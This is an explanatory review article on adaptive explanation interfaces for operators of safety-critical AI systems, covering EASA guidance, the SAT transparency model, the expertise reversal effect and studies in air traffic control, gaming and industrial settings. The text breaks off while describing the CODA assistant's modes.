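# Adaptive AI explanations for operators of safety-critical systems

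## What is an adaptive explanation interface?

An adaptive explanation interface shows an operator why an AI system recommends or does something, and automatically adjusts the amount, form or timing of that explanation to suit the person and the situation. For example, an AI tool in an air traffic control centre might predict a conflict between two aircraft and recommend turning one and changing the other's altitude. A trainee would see the predicted paths, the separation each option would leave and why the tool ranked a single turn lower. A controller with fifteen years' experience would see one line giving the expected separation and could open the rest. If that controller were also dealing with an engine failure elsewhere in the sector, the display would shrink to the two instructions and the expected separation.

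The three versions of the explanation are only illustrations. They all accompany the same recommendation, which comes from a scenario in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* that Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) presented to eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs).

The operator here is the controller. More generally, an operator is anyone who supervises or controls a system and is responsible for the decision, such as a pilot or a power grid engineer. Operators monitor and act on the system through displays, sounds and controls. These make up the human-machine interface (HMI), which includes the explanation interface. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of published designs, treats interactivity and the ability to adapt to different users as fundamental to explanation interfaces. The argument for adapting is that there is no typical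 user and that one person's needs change over time.

### Explanation, explainability and transparency

An explanation is information that tells the operator why the AI advises or does something. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the capability to provide a person with "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". The definition comes from the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which the aviation news outlet AIN (2024) covered. An adaptive interface tries to adjust the detail and timing to each person. Timing matters, for example, when an AI advises on how to keep two aircraft apart, because even a complete and accurate account of its reasoning doesn't meet EASA's definition if it appears after they have passed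 each other.

EASA also distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. Development explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want a very detailed view of the model's inner workings. Operators, whom EASA calls end users, need explanations that fit their current task, which EASA calls operational explainability.

Researchers have used "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses, which *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". In the first sense, automation is transparent when it is so unobtrusive that the user forgets it, as with a remote-controlled robot arm that responds without delay. In the second, it is transparent when it displays what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Work on explanation uses the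 second sense, and an interface's transparency level is how much it shows of the AI's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes.

Showing operators more of an AI system's workings does not guarantee that they will understand it better. Fennedy and colleagues point out that a conflict detection tool could display its whole neural network without helping the controller understand it. It could also warn that flight paths will converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes, which any controller understands, but this would reveal nothing about its internal logic. The warning may be true of the traffic and still not describe what led the tool to its recommendation. A faithful explanation describes what actually determined the AI's output, and an operator cannot tell from clarity alone whether an explanation is faithful.

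### Fixed, adaptable and adaptive explanations

In an adaptive explanation interface, the system itself changes the explanation. In an adaptable one, the operator changes it, for instance by choosing a detailed view at the start of a shift, and a fixed one gives everyone the same explanation. EASA does not use these labels, but it lists the same three arrangements as ways of setting the level of detail. The designer can set a default, the end user can customise it, or the system can adjust it to the context within "a predefined envelope set by design". This last condition rules out an interface that develops new ways of explaining while in service.

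To adapt, the system needs an operator model, which is a running estimate of the person's expertise, trust, workload or preferences, and an adaptation policy, which is a rule for choosing an explanation based on that estimate and the situation. Designers can write the policy by hand ("above this workload, show only the action and its outcome") or train it on data. EASA says that expertise, time pressure and trust should influence the level of detail. A novice may need more of the rationale than an experienced user, a time-critical situation calls for brevity, and a user with little trust in the system may ask for more information before accepting its advice.

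Changing the explanation is different from changing how much of the task the AI performs. EASA's classification of AI systems concerns how tasks are divided between the AI and the operator. At Level 2A, the AI helps the operator achieve the operator's own goal, and designers decide in advance who does which task. At Level 2B, the two work together towards a shared goal, and the division of tasks can shift during operation. In one of EASA's examples, the AI manages speed during a descent while the pilot controls attitude and trim.

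A sudden rise in the controller's workload could trigger either kind of change. The interface could cut the explanation from six lines to one, so the controller still decides but with less information. Or the AI could take over the turn while the controller watches. An experiment that makes both changes at once cannot show which one helped.

### The SAT model

A common scale for transparency is the US Army Research Laboratory's SAT model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It builds on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in the controlled system, what it means and what will happen next. The SAT model applies these three parts to what the operator needs to know about the AI, whereas Endsley's account concerns the operator's grasp of the whole environment.

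*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) works through the levels with a simulated robot mule, which carries supplies for an infantry squad and finds its own way to a rally point:

- Level 1 covers the AI's current state, its goals and its proposed action. The mule's display shows where it is, where it is going and what resources it has left.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the action and the constraints on it. The display shows which consideration currently outweighs the others, such as time or the need to conserve resources.
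- Level 3 covers the projected outcome and its uncertainty. The display shows predicted resource use and time to arrival, and a halo marks icons whose underlying information is uncertain.

In Endsley's account, each stage depends on the one before, so people cannot project how a situation will develop unless they understand it. Chen and colleagues make no such claim for SAT. They suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome (Levels 1 and 3), not the reasoning. The controller handling the engine failure gets that combination. The suggestion is plausible, but it means that in an emergency the operator loses the information most likely to expose a bad premise behind the advice.

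The mule study tested how much each level contributes. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the mule, and each used four displays: Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it. They understood the mule's reasoning better with three levels than with two, even though both displays contained the reasoning. Perhaps seeing the expected result helped people make sense of the reasons. They also predicted the mule's future state better with all three levels. The effects were modest, with eta squared (the share of variation in scores that the display accounts for) at about 0.06. Reported workload did not differ between displays, and adding the uncertainty halos did not improve results further.

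The model is now widely used in the field. Van de Merwe and colleagues collected 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, and eight of them used it. They also cite an earlier review that found researchers disagree about which information belongs at which level, so "Level 2" may mean rather different screens in two studies.

### How control work differs

Much research on explaining AI concerns tasks in which the user can stop and think. Fennedy and colleagues took the list of goals they discussed with controllers from a framework for explaining AI. The framework's original cases included estimating house prices, predicting diabetes risk and preparing for an exam about birds, none of which gets worse while the user reads an explanation.

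*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how every decision in a grid control room has a Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time the chosen action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in ten minutes and the remedy takes seven, the operator has three minutes to choose, including any time spent on the explanation. Rail emergencies can also demand decisions within minutes, and a pilot may have seconds. The network keeps changing, so an explanation can go out of date before the operator finishes it. Mistakes can also spread, since rescheduling one train on a dense railway can affect the entire traffic flow.

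Errors by a good AI system are rare, which makes them harder to catch. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. If a tool is wrong once in a thousand recommendations and a controller sees forty per shift, the controller will see a wrong one about every 25 shifts. Laboratory studies are too short for errors that rare, so experimenters raise the error rate, which gives participants far more reason to stay alert than a real controller has.

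Control rooms also run around the clock in shifts, and their crews share responsibility for the network with colleagues in other centres. An explanation therefore has readers besides the person who first sees it. Seven of the eight controllers in the study by Fennedy and colleagues said they would need explanations to justify a decision to a supervisor, and all eight wanted them for writing reports. EASA similarly considers it fundamental that both pilots in a cockpit work from the same data sources. An interface that tailors explanations to each person has to avoid giving crew members different accounts of the same event.

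These operators learn a good deal about a system in training, which lets them work out for themselves why it behaved as it did. EASA calls this prior knowledge latent explainability. Operators often have independent ways of checking as well. Grid engineers, for example, already explore remedies by hand and verify them in simulation, according to Mussi and colleagues. An explanation is most useful when it gives operators information they could not have worked out in the time available. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers in two earlier studies preferred a display with no explanation, and this may be part of the reason.

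### History

Programs have adapted explanations to their readers since the expert systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules. In 1982 Jerold Wallis and Edward Shortliffe rated the complexity of the rules in a medical system so that the program could leave out steps unsuited to the person asking. In 1988 Cécile Paris presented a program that described a device to experts by its parts and to novices by how it worked. Research on adaptive automation applied a similar idea to the division of labour between people and machines. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes agents that take over when a person is overloaded or too slow to react, and return control once the subtask is complete. Later systems built on neural networks lacked the readable rules that the early explanation programs had depended on. DARPA, the US defence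 research agency, announced its Explainable AI programme in August 2016, and Cappuccio and colleagues credit it with separating the generation of an explanation from its presentation through an interface. They add that most later work concentrated on the algorithms and relied on researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation. The aviation regulator EASA issued its first guidance on AI in December 2021 and, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025.

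### Less effort and better detection of errors

Designers adapt explanations for two purposes. One is to reduce workload, the mental effort a task demands relative to what the operator can give. The other is to help the operator notice when the AI is wrong. Measuring the second purpose means sorting decisions by whether the AI was right and what the operator did, as Chen and colleagues do:

| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
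|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Proper use | Disuse |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance, which Chen and colleagues call misuse, is accepting advice that the operator should have rejected. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. If 20 of 200 recommendations are wrong and the operator rejects 14 of those, the rate is 70%. An operator who accepted all 200 would be right 90% of the time but have a correct rejection rate of zero, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of error detection. An operator who rejected everything would have a rate of 100%, so the rate should be reported with the share of correct recommendations accepted. Chen and colleagues add a case that is not in the table, in which the operator overrides a wrong recommendation and substitutes another wrong action.

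Trust calibration, which means matching trust to how reliable the AI is in the case at hand, underlies these decisions. A better explanation should sometimes lower trust. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable ought to rely on it less.

The two purposes need not conflict. Van de Merwe and colleagues found a promising trend towards better performance without added workload across studies in which people responded to an AI's proposals or supervised it. Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase workload because people have more to read, but a well-chosen display can also spare the operator some checking.

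The hard part is deciding what to remove. EASA observes that a user who trusts the system may accept an explanation with fewer details. Giving trusting users less detail saves them effort when their trust is deserved, but when it isn't, it withholds detail from operators who are already too ready to accept the advice. A similar problem arises when the operator and the AI agree. The controllers whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed were less likely to want an explanation when the advice matched their own assessment. An interface that followed this preference would spare them a great deal of reading, but it would also show them the least when they and the AI had made the same mistake.

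## Do novices and experienced operators need different explanations?

Adapting explanations to expertise assumes that a trainee and a controller with fifteen years' experience work better with different explanations. Research on teaching supports this assumption well, but the support from research on people working with AI is less clear, partly because few experiments compare novices with experts and partly because "expert" can mean anyone from an air traffic control instructor to a skilled Minecraft player.

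### The expertise reversal effect

Teaching methods that work very well for beginners can stop working for more advanced learners and even hold them back. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews the studies that led to the discovery of this pattern and relates it to the limits of working memory.

People can hold only a few new items in mind at once. As they learn a subject, they build schemas, which are organised patterns in long-term memory that let them treat many items as one. A beginner has no schema for an algebra problem, so a worked example that sets out each step saves them a long search for the solution. Someone who already has the schema and reads the same example spends effort matching each step to a method they know, without learning anything new.

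The same could happen with an AI tool that explains why one aircraft should turn left. A trainee learns from the explanation how the two flight paths relate, but an experienced controller sees that at a glance. If the explanation follows a different order from the controller's own reasoning, the controller has to rework it before agreeing with it.

In a full reversal, novices do better with guidance and experts do better without it. Partial reversals, in which guidance makes a clear difference to only one group, are more common. Interface designers need to know which applies, because if detail helps novices and harms experts, a fixed display will work poorly for one group. If detail helps novices and makes little difference to experts, a detailed display for everyone may be good enough, and it avoids the risk of misjudging who is an expert.

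The evidence from teaching is extensive. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod that covers 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. But teaching studies usually measure what people have learned, whereas an operator has to make a good decision now. Operators also can't assume that an AI's reasoning is correct, as students generally can with a worked example. A step that seems redundant when the AI's advice is right may reveal the mistake when the advice is wrong.

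*Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026) found a partial reversal in a manual task. Novices and experts inserted needles into a phantom (a physical model used in place of a patient) using augmented reality cues. A cue showing the needle's trajectory made novices more accurate but gave experts no comparable gain. A window cue, however, reduced experts' completion time by about 12% and roughly halved their retreats. The experts benefited from a different kind of help, which an interface that simply shows experts less would not provide. These cues guided a hand movement and did not explain an AI's advice, so the findings apply to explanations only by analogy.

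### Student and expert air traffic controllers

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared novices and experienced operators in a realistic simulator. They recruited 21 people at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The 11 experts had an average of 15 years' operational experience, and most now taught at the school. The 10 students were in the last stage of training before their first posting to a control centre.

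An AI tool proposed ways to keep aircraft apart. It used a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible sets of flight paths and scores each one on the duration of any conflict, the length of the paths and the number of turns. It then recombines the best candidates and repeats the process. Each participant saw the tool's solutions in two forms:

- The black box display showed the chosen paths, the instructions to give in order, and the smallest distance that would separate the aircraft.
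- The heat map also showed the alternatives that the algorithm had explored. Green areas marked course changes that kept aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red areas marked those that did not. A controller could see, for instance, why an aircraft should not turn left, or how long it could safely wait before turning.

Participants had one warm-up scenario and one recorded scenario with each display. An eight-electrode electroencephalography (EEG) headset recorded their brain activity. The researchers estimated workload by dividing theta activity at the front of the head, which tends to rise with mental effort, by alpha activity further back, which tends to fall. Questionnaires covered whether participants were willing to use the tool and how they thought it would affect their work, such as by making them faster or more accurate.

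| Measure | Effect of the heat map | Students compared with experts | Did the heat map's effect depend on expertise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (EEG) | Lower (p = 0.034) | No clear difference (p = 0.454) | No evidence that it did (p = 0.939) |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = 0.048) | Higher among students (p = 0.002) | No evidence that it did (p = 0.427) |
| Perceived impact on work | No clear effect (p = 0.620) | Higher among students (p < 0.001) | No evidence that it did (p = 0.568) |

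The heat map reduced measured workload by about the same amount in both groups, whereas a full expertise reversal would have increased workload for the experts. With either display, students expected the tool to have a much larger effect on their work than experts did (eta squared 0.366). This difference therefore concerns attitudes to the AI tool as a whole and is not a reason to give the two groups different explanations.

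The evidence for the workload finding is weak, though. The heat map accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in the EEG index, while about 90%, calculated from the published figures, came from differences between people within the same group. This suggests that whether someone is a student or an expert is a poor predictor of their reading on the index, although some of the variation may reflect anatomy rather than effort. With 21 people and one recorded scenario per display, the experiment could also have missed a real difference between the groups. The students had completed nearly all their training, so they may already have had the schemas they needed. In that case, the study compared two fairly knowledgeable groups and did not test beginners.

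In the interviews, however, experts ultimately favoured the black box and warned that the heat map could clutter the display and hide critical information. Students generally preferred the heat map for its clarity. Experts may have favoured the black box because it already gave the proposed action and the expected separation, from which an experienced controller can probably judge a solution. Chen and colleagues suggest this combination for operators short of time. Yet the experts also said they needed more explainability before they could trust the tool. Participants thought the heat map better suited to training and planning than to live traffic. This would reconcile the experts' two views, since they could study the detail beforehand and use the simpler display while working.

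Cartocci and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately participants resolved conflicts, or how many errors they made. Their study therefore can't show whether the experts were right to prefer the black box.

### Explanations that distract skilled players

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) measured performance in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* and found a reversal. Participants worked with an AI-controlled robot to build a house in Minecraft as quickly as possible. The robot gathered materials and made some of the parts, while the human did all the building. The researchers wrote the robot's rules by hand as small decision trees, so they could show people exactly how it chose its actions. One explanation was a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, and another was the whole tree with the active branch highlighted.

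In a first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Explanations improved the higher levels of situation awareness: understanding how the robot made decisions and predicting what it would do next. They did not significantly change awareness of the current state, probably because viewers could already see the robot's screen.

When people played in the second experiment, novices performed better with explanations, but the more complex form overloaded them. Skilled players performed worse with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues attribute the decline to the attention the display took up, which hurt performance more than understanding the robot better helped it. An inaccurate explanation can't have been the cause, since the decision tree on the screen was the rule the robot actually followed.

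This is the clearest evidence that explanations can harm experts, but unlike in operational control, the robot gave no advice that a player could accept or reject. The experiment therefore measures the attention an explanation takes up, but not the benefit it might have in exposing a bad recommendation. The researchers also classified players as "experts" after the fact, based on how well they performed, and these players had no professional training in the task.

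Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tried a similar idea with an agent that had learned its behaviour. In this hierarchical agent, one part chooses a subtask, such as picking up an onion, and another carries it out. The researchers turned the chosen subtask into a short message to the human partner.

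The 38 participants played four 80-second sessions of the cooking game Overcooked with an AI partner. Fourteen received no explanation, 14 read the partner's messages as text, and 10 heard them spoken. Most were experienced gamers, with an average familiarity of 8.1 out of 10. The experiment therefore shows how people used to fast games respond to an AI partner that announces what it is doing, but it can't show how novices and experts differ.

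Scores improved by 11.20 points a session with audio explanations, 8.00 with text and 4.57 with no explanation. The difference was not significant (p = 0.151). Across the four sessions, the group without explanations averaged 125 points, compared with 114 for the two explanation groups combined. This difference was not significant either (p = 0.136).

The audio group may have improved faster only because it started lower. I estimate from the average scores and rates of improvement that it started at about 99 points and the group without explanations at about 118, and that both finished at roughly 132. The messages may have disrupted play at first, or the group without them may have had better players. A practice round without messages would have helped to separate these possibilities. Fernandes and Sardinha say the study had too few participants to detect medium-sized effects reliably, and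 describe it as exploratory.

The one clear difference was in people's bond with the agent, which they rated on a seven-point scale at 3.23 if they heard the messages, 4.26 if they received them as text and 4.65 if they got no explanation. The agent reconsidered its choice at every step of the game, so it sometimes announced one subtask and then did another. The messages accurately reported its choice at that moment but were a poor guide to what it would do next. Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until later sessions, which may have spared them disappointment when the agent changed course. It also means the text condition partly tested the effect of having no explanation.

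### When experienced controllers want an explanation

The same expert can want a full explanation at one moment and none at another. Fennedy and colleagues asked the eight licensed controllers in their study, who had an average of 7.8 years' experience, about 11 reasons for wanting an explanation. All eight wanted explanations for reports, six wanted them to learn from the AI, and six wanted them to understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Only one wanted an explanation when the AI's advice matched their own assessment, and then only on demand.

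The controllers were more divided about whether they wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the AI, and half said they did. One said they mostly had no use for the reasons after rejecting advice, while another said an explanation could completely change their decision. Both were qualified controllers, so a rule based on qualifications would treat them alike.

The explanations they wanted also did not match the goals they considered important. Of the 11 goals, they ranked ensuring safety highest (median rank 1.5) and writing reports near the bottom (median rank 9.25). The rankings did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.098), which is unsurprising with eight people. Still, a designer who focused on the most widely requested explanations could improve report writing more than traffic control.

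These interviews were about an imagined AI tool and included no novice group, but the controllers recalled that explanations had been very important in their own training. One said that after passing a certain hurdle, it becomes very difficult to explain things from a beginner's perspective. If that is common, experienced operators may be poor judges of what a trainee's display should contain, even though design teams will naturally ask them for advice.

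*From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, gives more direct support for tailoring. Experts wanted compressed signals that could quickly support or challenge their judgement, and they found detailed explanations a source of friction. Trainees found the compressed output insufficient. To challenge an expert's judgement, a short explanation should include the evidence most likely to change their mind, such as a third aircraft they may have missed, even if this takes longer to read.

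The study also distinguishes between helping operators check a judgement, reason through uncertainty and learn how to decide. Experts mostly need help checking their judgement, but even they could need help reasoning through an unfamiliar case.

### Novices and fluent explanations

Novices may gain the most from explanations but also be the most easily misled by them. Those who lack the knowledge to make a decision often can't check the reasons given for it either. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, concludes that explanations can improve performance under certain conditions, particularly for novices, but warns about over-reliance.

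Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that the style of the explanation matters. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. They sorted simulated security alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms, with the help of an AI recommendation. Each person handled four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation:

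- Confidence displays showed how likely the AI considered its answer to be correct.
- Written rationales gave the reasons in two or three sentences.
- Counterfactuals showed what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats.
- Hybrids showed a confidence bar and let the user open a written rationale.

Participants worked fastest with the written rationales, at 16.7 seconds per alert, but classified only 71% of alerts correctly. Accuracy was 78% with counterfactuals, which took 21.2 seconds per alert, and 82% with hybrids. Rajhans reports that novices trusted the written rationales too much, sometimes accepting them uncritically, while professionals preferred structured explanations or ones they could edit.

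That finding fits the idea that fluent text persuades people who can't check it, but the paper gives no separate figures for novices and professionals. It also measures "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about trust in automation, where a high score may only mean that people trusted the AI more. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the design guidelines as preliminary.

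One of Rajhans's guidelines recommends written rationales as the main explanation for junior analysts, with counterfactuals available if they want to go further. This is hard to reconcile with the results, because novices reportedly over-trusted written rationales. Starting them with counterfactuals might encourage more checking, but counterfactuals produced the highest reported workload (58.3 out of 100, compared with 42.1 for written rationales), and novices may struggle with them under time pressure.

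An interface for trainees could tie each reason to something they can verify. In air traffic control, for example, it could highlight the aircraft that rules out a left turn, so the trainee can check its position on the radar. A longer explanation would not achieve the same thing, since it may only add claims the trainee has to take on trust.

### Which kind of expertise matters?

Years of service are easy to look up, but they combine several things that could affect what explanations an operator needs. In the study by Cartocci and colleagues, the experts were on average 19 years older than the students, so the students' greater willingness to use AI may reflect their generation as much as their inexperience. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that dividing people into two groups oversimplifies expertise, which is a continuum and also depends on the kind of control work a person has done.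 For example, a controller who moves to a tower after fifteen years of guiding aircraft between airports has a long service record but little experience of tower work.

Knowledge of the particular task is a more promising guide than years of service. The theory behind expertise reversal concerns what a person already knows about the material, which years of service indicate only roughly. The experiments are consistent with this. Paleja and colleagues grouped people by performance in the game itself and found that explanations helped one group and harmed the other, while Cartocci and colleagues grouped people by career stage and found no such difference. But the first study measured performance in a game and the second measured brain activity in a simulator, so their different definitions of expertise may not explain their different results.

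Operators who know more about their field may know less about AI. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) describes a growing gap between newer experts, who understand AI well but know less about their field, and older experts, who know their field well but understand less about AI. A single scale from novice to expert can't represent both kinds of knowledge. A newly qualified grid engineer might understand what a confidence score means but need to know why a particular line is vulnerable. A veteran might see the vulnerability immediately but need a warning that the AI has little data on this kind of storm. Adding more detail to the same explanation would not meet both needs.

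Personality could matter as well. People with a high "need for cognition", the psychological term for the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, might open and study explanations that others ignore. However, Cartocci and colleagues, Rajhans, and Fernandes and Sardinha do not report measuring this trait, so their results give no basis for tailoring explanations to it. An operator who dislikes reading explanations also still needs the information in them, such as a warning that the AI has overlooked an aircraft.

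A designer could start by estimating the operator's task knowledge from training records and recent experience of the specific job, and treat familiarity with AI separately. This estimate would soon go out of date as the operator learned the system, and it would not show whether a particular case was routine or new to them. Judging that requires evidence from the operator's behaviour during the work.

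## What should the interface change, and what should stay fixed?

If a designer knows that a trainee needs more help than a veteran with a particular decision, the interface could give the trainee different facts, more detail, plainer words or a chart, and could do so without being asked. Operators can adjust easily to some changes. Others, such as moving a panel, make a familiar screen harder to read, and a few could hide a warning.

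### What can vary

Öberg (2026), in *When Interfaces Adapt*, a master's thesis on control-room displays, uses the example of a tank that separates crude oil from water. If too much water stays in the oil, an AI tool might advise the operator to adjust the process. Its explanation could vary in six ways:

- Content means which facts appear. An operator deciding whether to act needs the likely cause and the remedy, while one who has already acted needs to know what effect to expect.
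- Depth means how much supporting detail comes with those facts. The cause could take one line ("water level too high in the tank") or come with six hours of readings.
- Wording can follow the reader's vocabulary. Experienced operators know "BS&W", the industry's term for the sediment and water left in the oil, but a newcomer may need the full phrase.
- Modality is the choice between text, graphics and sound. A chart conveys how fast the water content is rising better than a sentence does, and a spoken message can reach an operator who is looking at another screen.
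- Timing matters because the process is slow. A new setting may take hours to have an effect, so part of the explanation may be more useful to the next shift than to the person who made the change.
- The explanation can appear unasked or wait for a request. A sudden rise in water content might open it automatically, while a slow drift might only add a small mark that the operator can click.

*Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) proposes a rule for when explanations should appear automatically in a food factory where AI checks camera images of trays and packages. When the AI's confidence is above 0.90, the operator sees only the verdict and a few statistics. Between 0.60 and 0.90, faint marks appear on the image and the operator can open the details. At 0.60 or below, the evidence opens automatically, showing the location of the suspected defect, the measurements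 and notes on uncertainty. If a mistake would have serious consequences, the evidence opens automatically at any confidence up to 0.90.

Aharari states that explanation should increase with risk, but the three-level rule ignores risk when the AI's confidence is above 90%. If the AI passes a package with 95% confidence, the operator sees only the verdict, however serious a mistake would be. Operators would therefore see the least evidence behind the AI's most confident mistakes. Showing them the evidence for a random sample of confident verdicts would give them some chance of noticing such mistakes. Aharari offers the thresholds as starting points and outlines a way to evaluate the design, but reports no test with users.

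### Layered explanations in an airport tower

Many designs vary the depth of an explanation by arranging it in layers. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes a layered design for the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a tool for the control tower at Alicante in Spain. ISA recommends the order in which aircraft should land and take off on the airport's single runway. One model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land, and an optimiser then looks for the order that lets the last aircraft clear the runway as early as possible.

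Construal level theory, from psychology, holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms, such as their general purpose, and about near events in concrete detail. The distance can be in time, in space, social, or in how likely the event seems. McDermott and Folds used the theory to arrange information for military commanders in six layers. The top layer gives the main outcome and takes about ten seconds to read, while the bottom layer contains all the data and takes more than an hour. Venditti and colleagues later cut the six layers to four, partly in response to feedback from controllers.

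Suppose an arriving aircraft, B, is first in the sequence and a departing aircraft, A, is second. B slows down unexpectedly and the optimiser swaps them. (The callsigns and times here are invented, but the format is ISA's.)

1. The controller first sees the new order. Magenta numbers on the electronic flight strips, which list the aircraft, now mark A as 1 and B as 2.
2. Hovering over A's number brings up its expected time on the runway, 10:42, and the fact that it goes two minutes before B. Hovering over B's number gives 10:44 and names A as the new number one. This is Level 2, which the controller should be able to read in under ten seconds.
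3. Clicking on the number opens Level 3, with the data and steps that led to the change. This can take up to a minute to read.
4. After the session, Level 4 provides a timeline of every sequence change for debriefing and training, which takes between one and five minutes.

Level 1 is a separate overview of expected traffic. It opens with a click and should take less than five seconds to read.

Venditti and colleagues describe Level 2 as giving the main reason for a change, but their sample wording gives only the new schedule and doesn't mention that B slowed down. A controller who was watching B can work that out, but one who was busy elsewhere has to open Level 3, probably when a minute is hard to spare. The added phrase "B slower than expected" would take a second or two to read and would tell the controller what to check.

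The theory also influences this design less than its name suggests. It associates near events with concrete detail, yet ISA offers the least detail while the aircraft are approaching and the most after they have gone. The choice of layer at each moment seems to depend on how much time there is to read, and the theory mainly contributes the idea of arranging information from abstract to concrete.

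ISA lets the controller choose the level, so it is adaptable rather than adaptive. Venditti and colleagues suggest that AI could one day estimate a controller's mental load and choose the level. So far they report only early sessions with simple prototypes, which helped them refine the layers but did not measure whether controllers made better or faster decisions.

### Six principles for control-room displays

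ISA fills in fixed phrases. Generative AI could go much further and compose new text, charts or whole panels to suit the situation. Öberg considered how far this should go in oil and gas, and derived six principles from a literature review and interviews with eight people:

1. Keep the layout stable. Adaptive content should appear only in regions that the designer has set aside for it.
2. Reserve colour and visual emphasis for deviations, alarms and critical states, and make an AI suggestion look different from an alarm.
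3. Leave the alarm list where it is, and add context to it, such as related measurements, earlier occurrences and possible actions.
4. Bring together information from scattered sources and show how the process develops over time, including the delayed effects of earlier actions. This also helps one shift hand over to the next.
5. Adapt less when time is short or the system is uncertain, and tell the operator when this happens.
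6. Tell operators why the interface highlights, filters or suggests something, and let them override or ignore it.

The main argument for a stable layout is that operators use their memory of the screen to work quickly. One operator told Öberg that they learn where everything is, and that changing the layout would slow their search for errors. An operator leader compared a display that changes with context to someone moving the folders on a computer desktop. Both worked in pulp and paper, where displays stay the same from day to day.

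Predictability also helps operators to interpret what they see. Control-room screens are largely grey so that a red value stands out. If an AI tool also used red for its suggestions, operators would have to work out each time whether red meant danger. Operators also treat an unexpected change in the interface as a possible fault. One interviewee, an AI specialist, warned that an adaptive display puts operators in a "danger zone" when there is little time to react, because they have to keep track of the display as well as the process.

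Öberg's mock-ups show what limited adaptation would look like for the oil-water separator. The plant diagram never changes, and the AI's advice always appears in the same panel. When a problem develops, a warning triangle appears on the affected tank. Pressing the triangle opens a window, always in the same place, that lists possible causes, suggested actions and the likely consequences of doing nothing.

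The third and fifth principles are in tension. Operators have the most use for extra context when an alarm creates a high workload (third principle), but the interface should adapt less when time is short (fifth principle). One way to satisfy both is to prepare a brief explanation for each important alarm in advance and always show it in the same place. The system would then only have to select the explanation.

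The evidence for the principles is thin. Öberg's abstract describes all eight interviewees as operators, but the thesis lists only one operator and one operator leader among them. The three people from oil and gas were a process control designer, a project leader and a performance manager, so the thesis has no direct evidence from operators in the industry it concerns. The operator and the operator leader agreed that the layout should stay stable, but one was open to predictions from the AI, while the other saw no need for forecasts of trends that operators can already anticipate.

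The workshop was an even weaker test. Six interface designers met online for an hour, and Öberg showed them three of the six principles, those on layout, emphasis and alarms. They had ten minutes to read the principles and sketch a display. Four used only the alarm principle and two combined all three. All six found the principles clear, but no operator took part, nobody built a working display, and no group made sketches without the principles for comparison. Many of the sketches also relied on buttons to fetch information, so they provided little evidence about displays that adapt automatically. Öberg calls the result a first indication of relevance and says the full set of principles remains untested.

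### What controllers asked of CODA

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) reports more specific requests from operators. Their European research project developed the COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), which takes over routine tasks such as standard transponder code changes. The controller keeps every task involved in separating aircraft. CODA adapts who does a task rather than how much it explains, but the controllers' comments concern problems that any changing interface would have.

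CODA has three modes. In Manual, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task, notifies the controller and gives them a short time to veto it.

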